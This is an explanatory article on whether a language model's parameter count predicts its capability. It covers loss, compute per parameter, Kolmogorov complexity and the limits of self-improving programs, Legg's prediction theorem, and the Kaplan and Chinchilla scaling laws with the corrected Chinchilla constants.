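# Does model size predict capability? Parameter counts, capability density and description length

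## What are a model's parameters, and why would their number matter?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text using a long list of numbers, called parameters, which an automatic training process sets. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, and developers often put that number in their products' names. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), for example, presents Meta's models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, abbreviated 8B, 70B and 405B. People tend to read such figures as a rough ranking of ability. Judging whether they should takes both measurement and theory. Theory matters because a longer list of parameters is also a longer description of the model, and a more capable model might seem to need a longer description.

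### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Llama 3 has a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and its tokens average 3.94 characters on a sample of English text. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

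The loss measures how well a model predicts a test text. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the surprise for that token is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The loss is the average surprise over the text, so lower is better. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits.

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, a 200-line Python program published in February 2026, trains and runs a language model small enough to check by hand. Blind guessing among the 27 tokens in its vocabulary gives each a probability of 1/27, for a loss of ln 27, or about 3.3. A commenter on b44's *Show HN* post, which presents a browser version of the program, quotes Karpathy's result that the loss falls to around 2.37 over 1,000 training steps. Since e to the power 2.37 is about 10.7, the trained model is on average as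 uncertain as someone guessing blindly among about 11 tokens. This loss is of little use for comparison with a model that has a different vocabulary. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) give the same warning about the constants in their formulas in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a founding study of how loss depends on size.

Training starts from arbitrary parameter values. The computer runs the model on a batch of text, calculates the loss, works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower that loss, and nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers it. Kaplan and colleagues repeated this 250,000 times for a typical model, with about half a million tokens in each batch. Anything stored in the parameters, including any facts or rules of grammar, got there because it helped to predict text, not because someone typed it in.

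Loss averages over everything in a text, including punctuation, while users care about narrower abilities, such as answering a chemistry question or fixing a broken program. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks usually scored by the share the model gets right. A model can lower its loss by improving at things no benchmark tests, so a finding about size and loss does not necessarily hold for size and benchmark scores.

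### What one parameter does

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025). Each layer has two parts. The attention part mixes in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. Both consist almost entirely of matrices, rectangular grids of parameters.

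To multiply a vector by a matrix of parameters, a computer repeatedly multiplies a number from the vector by a parameter and adds the result to a running total. Each parameter therefore requires one multiplication and one addition each time the model processes a token. Some software counts the pair as a single operation, but Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two because chip specifications usually do.

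Summed over the whole network, this gives the widely used rule that a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process a token. Training needs about 6N per token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, attributes the other 4N to two further multiplications of the same size for every matrix, one to find how the loss depends on the matrix's own parameters and one to pass the corresponding information back to the previous layer. An 8B model therefore needs about 16 billion operations for each token it reads or writes, and about 48 billion for each token it trains on.

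An exercise in the same chapter shows how parameters are distributed within a model. The model has 64 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers, feed-forward parts four times as wide as the vectors, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each layer has about 67 million parameters in attention and 201 million, or three quarters of the layer's total, in the feed-forward part. With the vocabulary matrices added, the model has about 17 billion parameters (the chapter rounds along the way and gets 16 billion).

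A model like this is dense, meaning that it uses all the parameters of every layer to process each token. Each parameter also stores part of what the model learned in training. Adding a billion parameters therefore gives the model more room for what it learns, but also adds about two billion operations per token. If the bigger model scores better, we can't tell from that comparison alone whether the extra storage or the extra computation made the difference.

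Even ordinary models store parameters that they don't use for every token. The table that turns tokens into vectors has one row per vocabulary entry, and the model looks up only the row it needs. In Llama 3 8B, this table holds roughly 524 million parameters, and each token uses 4,096 of them. Kaplan and colleagues left such tables out of N and found that their results followed a much cleaner trend. Whether to count these parameters matters a good deal for small models. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), where the vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, the input and output matrices make up between 15% and 67% of all parameters.

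Some computation uses no parameters. Attention compares each token with the earlier ones, and the computation this takes grows with the length of the text, while the number of parameters stays the same. The 2N rule leaves this out. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the full count, which reduces to 2N only for large models, or for short texts and small vocabularies. By the textbook's estimate, the comparisons take more computation in training than everything else combined once the text is longer than eight times the vector length, or about 33,000 tokens for vectors of 4,096 numbers.

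Some models are deliberately designed to store more parameters than they use on any one token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward part of a layer with several, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, typically two. Suppose we gave every layer of the 17-billion-parameter model eight experts of the original size and sent each token through two. Leaving aside the small component that chooses the experts, the model would store about 108 billion parameters and use about 30 billion on any one token. Engineers call the first figure its total parameters and the second its active parameters. Either can be given as the model's size, though the total is more than three times the active count.

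### From parameters to bits

A model's file size is its number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which is two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. Willison (2023) gives the same conversion for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 140 gigabytes.

The file needs a program to run it, but that program can be very short. Karpathy describes the 200 lines of microgpt as the full algorithm for training and running a model of this kind, and everything else as "just efficiency". Julio points out in *Demystifying AI* that microgpt has 4,192 parameters and large models have hundreds of billions, but the core algorithm is the same. Nearly all the length of a large language model is therefore in its parameters, which connects the engineer's question about size with an older one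 from mathematics.

The description length of an object is the number of bits it takes to specify it. One way to specify a string of digits is to give a program that prints it. The string's Kolmogorov complexity, written K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, which is the same for every string.

A Python program can print a million sevens in 18 characters, or 144 bits: `print("7"*1000000)`. A million digits from rolls of a fair ten-sided die will almost certainly have no pattern to exploit, so a program that prints them has to contain them in some form. At 3.32 bits per digit, that takes about 3.3 million bits, or 415 kilobytes. A random sequence might happen to have a pattern, but there are far fewer short programs than sequences, so fewer than one sequence in 500,000 has a program that saves even 20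 bits.

The first million digits of pi look as patternless as the die rolls, but a few lines of code can calculate them, so their K is small. K does not measure how much computation the program needs, so a program that finishes in a second counts the same as an equally long one that runs for a billion years. Kolmogorov complexity therefore measures something close to a model's storage and leaves out its computation, whereas the parameter count of a dense model mixes the two.

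K also has a practical drawback, because there is no general method for finding it. Schubert (1974) notes that most nontrivial problems of program minimization are unsolvable. For a real model, the size of the file plus the code to run it gives an upper limit on K, but the shortest description might be slightly or much shorter than 16 gigabytes.

### The intuition and what it predicts

Intuitively, a more capable system needs a longer description, because it presumably contains more knowledge and more methods, all of which have to be written down somewhere. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes a passage in which John von Neumann proposed a "critical size" for machines that build other machines. He thought that each generation comes out simpler than the last below that size, while above it the offspring can be more complex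 than the parent. Yampolskiy treats the relation between a system's intelligence and the minimum size of its source code as an open question.

A long description is not enough to make a program capable, as Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* argues. Random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity, so a program could raise its own by adding "a bucket of random bits" without getting any better at mathematics. Similarly, an 8B language model already fills 16 gigabytes before training, and if its starting values are truly random, even its shortest description takes gigabytes, yet it writes gibberish.

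That does not settle whether length is necessary. Alan Turing guessed in 1950, in another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, the mechanism could be short even though the filled notebook is long. In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, a message to a mailing list on artificial intelligence, Matt Mahoney asked whether a simpler program could make up for having less knowledge by using brute-force computation. If it can, a short description with a lot of running time might replace a long description.

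Applied to language models, the intuition suggests three claims that people can check:

1. With a fixed training recipe, larger models do better. The recipe is everything about how developers make a model apart from its size: the architecture, the data and the training method.
2. Some abilities have a minimum size, a number of parameters below which no model has them.
3. Size predicts capability across different recipes and different years, so that a 70B model should beat an 8B model whoever made them and whenever.

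These claims differ greatly in strength, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another. Researchers can test the effect of size under a fixed recipe by training models of different sizes and comparing them. Kaplan and colleagues did this with models from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, and from the results they expected still larger models to perform better. But such an experiment can't rule out that a different recipe would get the same result with a tenth of the parameters.

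A minimum size is much harder to establish, because the failure of every small model so far is weak evidence about the small models that nobody has trained. The exception is a task that requires arbitrary information. If a model must reproduce a billion random bits from memory, the model and its code must together hold about a billion bits, however the model is trained. By contrast, any minimum size for long multiplication must come from something other than the number of possible questions, because the schoolbook method fits on a page and works for numbers of any length.

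The strongest claim is that size predicts capability across recipes and years, and buyers and regulators rely on it when they compare models by parameter count. It also appears in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Act cite a recital (a passage of its explanatory preamble) under which models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as showing "significant generality". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission's later guidelines instead use a threshold of 10²³ operations of training computation, which depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of data. By the rule of 6N operations per token, a model with a billion parameters would reach that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, and an 8B model after about 2 trillion.

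The parameter count and the number of training operations both leave out most of what goes into making a model, including the quality of its data. Meta kept the architecture of Llama 3 close to that of Llama 2, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* credits the gains mainly to better and more varied data, along with a larger scale of training.

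## In theory, must a more capable program be longer?

A precise form of the idea that a more capable program must be longer comes from a debate about recursive self-improvement (RSI). In RSI, a program writes a better version of itself, which writes a better one still, and so on. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, argues against it partly on the grounds that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity or K. If a more capable program must have a larger K, then no program can write one more capable than itself. The claim about K is nearly right, but the argument fails because a more capable program need not have a larger K.

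### Why K barely grows

Call the original program P₁, and suppose that running it produces P₂, that running P₂ produces P₃, and so on. To specify the nth program, nobody has to write it out. It is enough to give P₁, the number n, and a fixed instruction to run each program in turn until the nth appears. Therefore

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + (bits needed to write n) + c,

where c is the length of the fixed instruction. Writing n in such a way that a computer can tell where the number ends takes at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits. For the billionth program in the chain, that comes to about 41 bits, or a little over five bytes.

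K can still grow along such a chain, so Mahoney's statement is not strictly true. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc in which each machine builds a copy of itself, with the model number in its memory raised by one. The chain contains infinitely many different machines, and only finitely many machines can have a K below any given limit, so some machine must build one with a larger K than its own. But the extra bits only encode the model number, and the thousandth machine can do no more than the first.

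Mahoney later gave a more formal version in a paper that Yampolskiy summarises. A goal is a function that scores every possible output numerically, and each program runs under a time limit. One program improves on another only if its output scores higher at some time limit. A self-improving program starts an endless chain in which each program improves on the one before. Mahoney proved that the K of the nth program grows no faster than log n, treating K(P₁) as a constant, and concluded that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

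The proof assumes that no program in the chain takes in outside information. If a program reads a book, the description of its successors has to include the book, and K can rise by as much information as the book contains. Mahoney intended this restriction. Denis (2008), in *Re: A model of RSI*, quotes a message in which Mahoney excludes machine learning and human education from RSI, on the grounds that RSI uses only information available at the start. The bound therefore doesn't apply to a language model that learns from text.

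### Does capability need a larger K?

Even for a closed chain, the conclusion about knowledge doesn't follow. Mahoney defines one program as an improvement on another if it scores higher within a time limit, but K doesn't depend on running time. Every program in an endless chain can therefore improve on the last while K rises by only five bytes over a billion steps. The theorem is compatible with gains in capability of any size, huge or tiny.

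*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, replies to a Twitter user called Anton who later revived the argument. One comment on the post gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero after one game of self-play and AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games have the same source code, apart from the few characters that set the number of games, so their K is almost equal, but only the second is a strong opponent without further training.

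*Complexity and Intelligence* makes the same point with a program that simulates evolution among 10⁴⁴ competing organisms and prints the winner. However intricate the winner is, its K is no larger than the program's, since running the program produces it. McCabe observes that a billion PCs probably have a K within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's, although they can do far more work.

A less skilled program can also have a higher K, as a network with random parameters does. Basing a program's predictions on several megabytes of false data likewise raises its K. Another comment on the LessWrong post compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured points and draws straight lines between them. The other stores the ball's starting position and velocity and the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second is more accurate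 and could easily be shorter.

Chess endgame tables show on a grand scale how a short program can replace a long one. For every position with up to seven pieces on the board, the tables give the result of perfect play, and a program that consults them never makes a losing mistake in a drawn or won position. There are about 3.1 trillion ways to place seven different pieces on 64 squares, before anyone considers which seven pieces they are, and the files fill terabytes. But they contain nothing that the rules of chess don't already imply. A short program can generate them by working backwards:

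1. List every position and mark those where the player to move is checkmated as lost.
2. Mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
3. Repeat the second step until no more positions change, and mark the rest as draws, along with stalemates.

The K of the tables is therefore at most the combined length of this program and the rules of chess, which is a few pages. Given enough time, a program that rebuilt the tables from scratch before each move would play exactly as well as one that looked the move up, but it would lose on time in any game played with a clock.

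One version of the argument holds despite these examples. Suppose that P₁ is the shortest program at its level of capability, and that every program at the next level has a K larger by more than a few bytes. Then P₁ can't write any of them without outside information. Some commenters on the LessWrong post read Anton this way. Others replied that few programs are the shortest at their level, and that one written by people is unlikely to be. One of them also objected that even the shortest program at a given level might go through a long process of self-improvement before it answers. Everything that process achieves counts as the starting program's capability, so K doesn't reflect the improvement, however large it is.

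The argument is also right that some information has to come from outside. If someone flips a coin and hides the result, neither a program nor any successor it writes can deduce it. But a program can improve a great deal without such information. For example, a program can know the axioms of a branch of mathematics without knowing all the theorems that follow from them, and a better program could find more of those theorems in the same time.

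### Predictors and the sequences that defeat them

A theorem from 2006 establishes a minimum program length for one kind of capability, prediction, which is the task on which developers train language models. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a program can generate. A predictor is a program that takes the bits so far and outputs a guess at the next one. It must always give an answer eventually, but there is no limit on the time or memory it can use. The predictor learns a sequence if it makes a finite number of mistakes on it, however large.

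Some complex sequences are trivial to learn. One example is a sequence of 2n random bits followed by endless 0s. Any program that generates it has to contain the random bits in some form, so its complexity K is more than n, and n can be as large as we like. Yet a predictor that always outputs 0 makes no mistakes after the first 2n bits. Legg points out that a single predictor can also learn every sequence that repeats a fixed string, no matter how long and random the string is. The predictor doesn't need to contain the string because it can copy it from the data.

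For any predictor p, there are other sequences on which it gets every bit wrong, and Legg's proof shows how to build one. A second program, q, runs p on an empty input and writes down the opposite of its output. It then runs p on the bits written so far, writes down the opposite of the new output, and repeats this step for ever. If p always outputs 0, for instance, q writes 1111 and so on. If p starts with 0 and then repeats the last bit, q writes 1010 and so on. Because q consists of p and a few fixed instructions, the K of its sequence is at most K(p) + c.

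The minimum length follows in two steps. Suppose that p learns every sequence whose K is at most n. It fails on the sequence from q, so the K of that sequence must be greater than n. But we already know that it is at most K(p) + c, and therefore

K(p) > n − c.

This is known as a diagonal argument, and it also works for predictors that output probabilities, as language models do. In that case q writes whichever bit p rates as less likely. The probability of that bit can't exceed one half, so the loss never falls below ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit, which is what blind guessing would achieve. (Legg allows for a small error here, because q may have to estimate the probabilities.)

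A predictor need not be much longer than this minimum. Legg describes one that learns every sequence with a K of up to n and is about n + 2 log₂ n bits long, apart from a constant. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,021 bits. The predictor contains a large number, h, which is the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced enough bits, then follows the first of those h, in a fixed order, whose output matches the sequence so far. Without h, it could not distinguish a slow program from one that will produce nothing more.

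So ability and length do rise together, almost bit for bit, when the task is to learn every sequence up to a given complexity. That task differs in two ways from anything a user of a language model wants.

The first difference is that the theorem is about learning every sequence. Its proof uses p's prediction at each step to construct one sequence that p gets wrong. For a language model, the equivalent would be a text made up of the token the model rated least likely at each point. Nobody writes such text, and the text would be different for a different model. A predictor could fail on any number of these sequences and still learn all the ones that people care about.

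The second difference is how long the hard sequences take to generate. Legg proves that one fixed predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough. After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, keeps those whose output matches the data, and uses the first of them to predict the next bit. If a fast enough program generates the sequence, the predictor eventually reaches that program and keeps using it. So only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a long predictor.

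This lemma is the closest the theory comes to a direct answer. It shows that a short program can learn to predict any sequence that a real computer could feasibly generate. It doesn't imply that a tiny language model could be excellent, because the predictor may need about 2²⁰² steps, roughly 6 × 10⁶⁰, to predict the bit that follows the first 100. It can also make a vast number of mistakes before it settles on the right program. Legg suggests that a realistic theory would have to limit the computation of both the predictor and the sequence, and account for how quickly the predictor learns, which makes the analysis much harder. Experiments are needed to find out whether neural networks can make up for being shorter with a practical amount of extra computation, and researchers have tried this with very small networks.

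The diagonal argument still holds when complexity includes running time. It applies to any measure under which reversing a bit adds little complexity, so a predictor that learns everything up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. But if the measure combines length and running time, the predictor can be a short program that reaches that complexity by running for a long time.

The theorem shows that a predictor must be long to have a certain very general ability, but being long isn't enough. *Complexity and Intelligence* makes the same point about a similar result on the halting problem, which is to tell whether a program will ever stop. A program that solves it for all programs up to a certain size must be about that size itself. But according to the essay, a typical Turing machine with 500 internal states probably comes nowhere near solving it for all 500-state machines,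 and it would be astonishing if one solved it even for all 50-state machines.

Even where longer predictors are better, we can't always identify them by proof. Legg shows that in any consistent formal system, once n is large enough, no particular program can be proved to learn all sequences of complexity up to n. For reasonable choices of formal system and computer, he puts this threshold at around 1,000 bits. He concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

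### How much of a parameter file is description?

The bound on self-improving programs is a special case of a general rule that McCabe cites: the K of a function's output is at most the K of the function plus the K of its input, plus a constant. Training is a function too. Its inputs are the data and a random seed, a short number from which the software generates all the network's starting values, and its output is the finished parameters, or weights. So

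K(weights) ≤ K(training code) + K(data) + length of the seed + c.

The rule requires that repeating the training gives exactly the same weights. If the hardware introduces random rounding differences, the total must also include a description of them.

The number of parameters appears in the formula only as a setting in the training code, which takes a few bytes to write. If the starting values of an 8B model are generated from a 64-bit seed, the shortest description of the untrained 16-gigabyte file is no longer than the seed plus the code that expands it. The description also stays short after training if the training data have a short description. A network that learns Go from self-play needs no data beyond the rules of the game, so playing more games or adding more parameters leaves the upper limit on its K almost unchanged.

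For a language model, the data are by far the largest item. The 16-gigabyte file contains 128 billion bits. If a good compressor can store text at three bits per token, a training set of 43 billion tokens takes up about the same space, and with any less text the K of the weights must be smaller than the file. With a trillion tokens, the compressed text alone would take 375 gigabytes, so the formula gives a weaker limit than the file size does and doesn't show how much smaller than the file K might be.

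One reason for the weak limit is that it charges for the whole of the text, including details that left no trace in the weights. Prequential coding, a method that codes each piece of data with a model trained on the pieces before it, gives a tighter estimate. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the training code and the seed but not yet the data. The procedure is as follows:

1. Both start with the same untrained model. The sender uses its probabilities to encode the first batch of text, at a cost of −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p.
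2. The receiver decodes the batch, and both train their copy of the model on it.
3. The sender encodes the next batch with the improved model, which usually takes fewer bits, and they continue until the text runs out.

At the end, the receiver has the complete text and the trained weights, although the sender never transmitted the weights. The length of the transmission in bits is the sum of the losses during training. Adding the lengths of the code and the seed gives an upper bound on the K of the text and the weights together.

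We can estimate how much of that total belongs to the weights by subtracting the number of bits the text would have needed if the sender had used the finished model from the start. The remainder is the extra bits needed because the model predicted less well earlier in training. Suppose an 8B model is trained on a trillion tokens in a single pass, and its loss during training averages 0.05 bits per token (an illustrative figure) above its final loss. The remainder is then 50 billion bits, or 6.25 gigabytes, which is well under half the size of the file. This is an estimate, not a strict limit, and it depends on the training method as well as the weights, since a slower method gives a larger remainder even if it produces the same model.

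These shorter descriptions take a lot of computation to use. At about 48 billion operations per training token, the receiver in this example has to perform 4.8 × 10²² operations before the model can answer anything. With the file in memory, the model needs about 16 billion operations to process a token, three trillion times fewer. Just as endgame tables store results that could be computed from the rules of chess, the file stores the results of running the training code on the data, so that nobody has to repeat the computation.

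K is therefore the wrong measure for most practical questions about a model's size. The length of the shortest description from which a computer can produce the same answers at a given speed matters more to users. File size is closer to that length, but is only an upper limit on it. Another file might give the same answers just as fast in half the space, and the theory doesn't establish whether one exists.

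### Information limits in recent work on self-improvement

Two papers from 2026 try to say what a self-improving system can't do, and both concede a good deal about what it can.

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, starts from the data-processing inequality, which implies that nothing a program computes from background information and observations of an unknown mechanism can contain more information about the mechanism than those inputs do. Zenil accepts this limit but argues that it can't be used to choose between methods, since all of them are below it and some get much closer than others.

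Zenil's example is a list of zeros with a single 1 at an unknown position. If the list has 1,024 entries, it contains all 10 bits needed to specify the position. A program that has time to read only half the list gains 5.5 bits on average, and with more time it can gain up to the full 10, even though the list hasn't changed. Zenil calls what a program can extract within its computing budget accessible information, and more computation can increase it without breaking any law about information. Similarly, a large number determines its factors, but someone who has the number still has to compute them.

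The rewritten version of the paper withdraws part of the original claim. The original was meant to prove that a model must degenerate if its own output makes up an ever larger share of its training data and the share of outside data falls towards zero. The new version includes a counterexample in a simplified setting without sampling errors. Outside data makes up half of the training data in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on. Its share approaches zero, but after 99 rounds only a hundredth of the original error remains. The outcome depends on the cumulative influence of the outside data, so its share in any one round can be tiny.

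Zenil argues that generating more data is not in itself an improvement. A model that trains only to match its own output can at best become an exact copy of itself. To improve, he says, it needs an independent test of success, such as the rules of a game, a program that checks proofs or a measurement of running time. He therefore sees no contradiction in a chess program that improves through self-play. He considers open-ended improvement much harder, because the tests themselves have to get better. The tests he lists are short, and a proof checker adds very little to the K of a system even though it can guide a very long process of improvement.

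*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) states the limit in terms of which problems programs can solve at all. It groups yes-or-no tasks into layers, each containing every task that programs can decide with the help of a given resource, such as a database or a teacher who answers questions. An agent with access to the resource stays in the same layer however often it rewrites itself, even if it also rewrites the part that does the rewriting. The proof resembles that of the bound on Pₙ. One program can simulate the agent's whole history of revisions, so it can decide any task that the process as a whole decides.

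The limit is real but very loose. Even with no outside resource, the layer contains every yes-or-no task that a computer program can decide given unlimited time and memory, so a weak program and a strong one can both belong to it. Lu says that the theorem does not limit practical improvement, and the paper's experiments include an improvement of this kind. Programs had to identify a hidden rule with 12 unknown bits by asking a teacher 12 questions. Lu measured the share of all inputs that the replies had already settled, averaged over the course of the questioning. After different inputs became common, programs that revised their way of choosing questions averaged 49.7%, compared with 9.4% for those that kept the old way. A simple method with no self-revision, which chose the question that looked most useful on the current sample, did better still, at 53.2%, and needed less computation than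 the self-revising programs.

Lu's proof about these questions also establishes a limit that holds even if a program rewrites itself between questions. After q yes-or-no answers, a deterministic program can be in at most 2^q different states, so it needs at least r answers to identify any one of 2^r possible rules. If nothing else distinguishes the rules, it also needs r bits of storage to remember which one it found.

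## How much does adding parameters lower prediction error?

Theory leaves open how much extra parameters help in practice, so researchers measure it. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the resulting losses. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that, given plenty of data, the loss follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

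L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076,

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The returns diminish quickly, since halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The loss also fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095.

The fits in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also implied that a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The paper states, "Big models may be more important than big data." Over the next two years, developers mostly made models larger and kept the amount of data about the same. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG has 530 billion parameters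 and was trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

### The Chinchilla experiments

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind overturned this rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they varied model size at each of nine fixed amounts of computation. The loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones used up the computation before training on enough text. They then tracked how the best size changed with the amount of computation. In another set, they trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss for each amount of computation.

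Both methods found that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the computation, a developer should use about 3.2 times as many of each. The best ratio was roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues' results differ from those of Kaplan and colleagues partly because of the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually during training, and the final loss is lowest if the decline lasts about as long as the training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every length of training, so the losses they measured partway through a run were higher than those of a run planned to end at that point. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that trends among very small models lead to different predictions from trends among larger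 ones. In a direct test with 10²¹ operations, a model of about 2.8 billion parameters, sized by the newer rule, reached a lower final loss than one of about 4.7 billion, sized by the older rule.

Chinchilla, a large language model, was trained with about the same amount of computation as Gopher. It has 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects.

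The comparison is imperfect because it covers only two large models, which also differ in the algorithm used to update their parameters. Still, the models come from the same company and have the same basic architecture and nearly the same sources of text. The one with a quarter of the parameters is better, so ranking the two by parameter count would put them in the wrong order.

### What the formula says about size

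Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to all their results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each term has its own interpretation:

- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, however much they know.
- A/N^α is the extra loss due to limited size. Even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor.
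- B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited training. It covers both the finite sample of text and the finite number of training steps.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with the loss in nats per token. For Chinchilla, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion, they give

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Doubling the model to 140 billion parameters on the same data would reduce the middle term from 0.083 to 0.066 and the total loss by only 0.9%. Doubling the data instead would lower the loss by 1.5%. Even an infinitely large model trained on the original data would lower it by only 4%. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for models with ample data gives a 5% reduction in loss for every doubling of size and sets no lower limit on the loss, though they noted that the trend must level off eventually.

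Because the formula adds the two shortfalls, more data can make up for fewer parameters. Halving Chinchilla's parameters to 35 billion raises the size term from 0.083 to 0.106. To match Chinchilla's loss, the smaller model's data term must fall from 0.163 to 0.141, which takes about 2.4 trillion tokens, 1.7 times as many as Chinchilla used.

The exchange soon becomes expensive. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 40 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla, and one with 3.5 billion would need about 6,300 trillion. Below a certain size no amount of data is enough. With unlimited data the last term disappears and the loss is E + A/N^α. Setting this equal to the target loss L and solving for N gives the minimum size:

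N_min = (A/(L − E))^(1/α).

For Chinchilla's loss, L − E is 0.247 and N_min comes out at about 2.9 billion parameters.

The minimum size follows from the form of the equation, in which the size term doesn't depend on the data, so it is weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that some abilities have a minimum size. Hoffmann and colleagues did not train any model on close to unlimited data. The result also depends heavily on the constants, some of which were wrong.

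### The corrected constants

The first sign of trouble was that the formula disagreed with the other experiments in the same paper. The best split of a budget is the point where 1% more parameters would help exactly as much as 1% more tokens, because at that point there is nothing to gain by trading one for the other. In terms of the formula, this means that

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 for the parameter term and 0.046 for the data term, so the formula implies that the team should have trained a smaller model on more data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) calculated that the fitted formula calls for about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods and Chinchilla itself are close to 20.

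To find out why, they reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper. They read each model's size and computation from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They left out five of the 245 usable points, which had extremely little data per parameter and unusually high losses. They fitted the same formula to the other 240 and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these constants, the two sides of the equation for Chinchilla are 0.028 and 0.027, which puts the model almost exactly at the best split.

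A lead researcher on the original study confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early because the team averaged the errors over all the data points instead of adding them up. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper added further error, changing the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The early stop also explains why the original margins of error were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such narrow margins would have required about 600,000 training runs.

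The corrections barely change the formula's prediction for Chinchilla, but they greatly change the minimum size. The table shows the results of the same calculation with four sets of constants.

| Constants | Loss for 70B parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Tokens a 35B model needs to match it | Minimum size to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.94 | 2.4 trillion | 2.9 billion |
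| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.92 | 2.6 trillion | 3.9 billion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.97 | 3.6 trillion | 11 billion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with the five outliers | 2.01 | 8.6 trillion | 22 billion |

The predicted loss varies by less than 5% depending on which fitted constants are used, but the minimum size of a model that could match Chinchilla varies more than sevenfold. A 7B model could match Chinchilla with enough text under the published constants, but not with any amount of text under the corrected ones. The minimum size is so sensitive because it depends on L − E, a small difference between two larger numbers, raised to a power of about three. L is the loss to be matched, and E is the loss of an infinitely large model after infinite training, so E can't be measured directly. The standard error of E in the corrected fit is 0.03, about a fifth of L −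 E.

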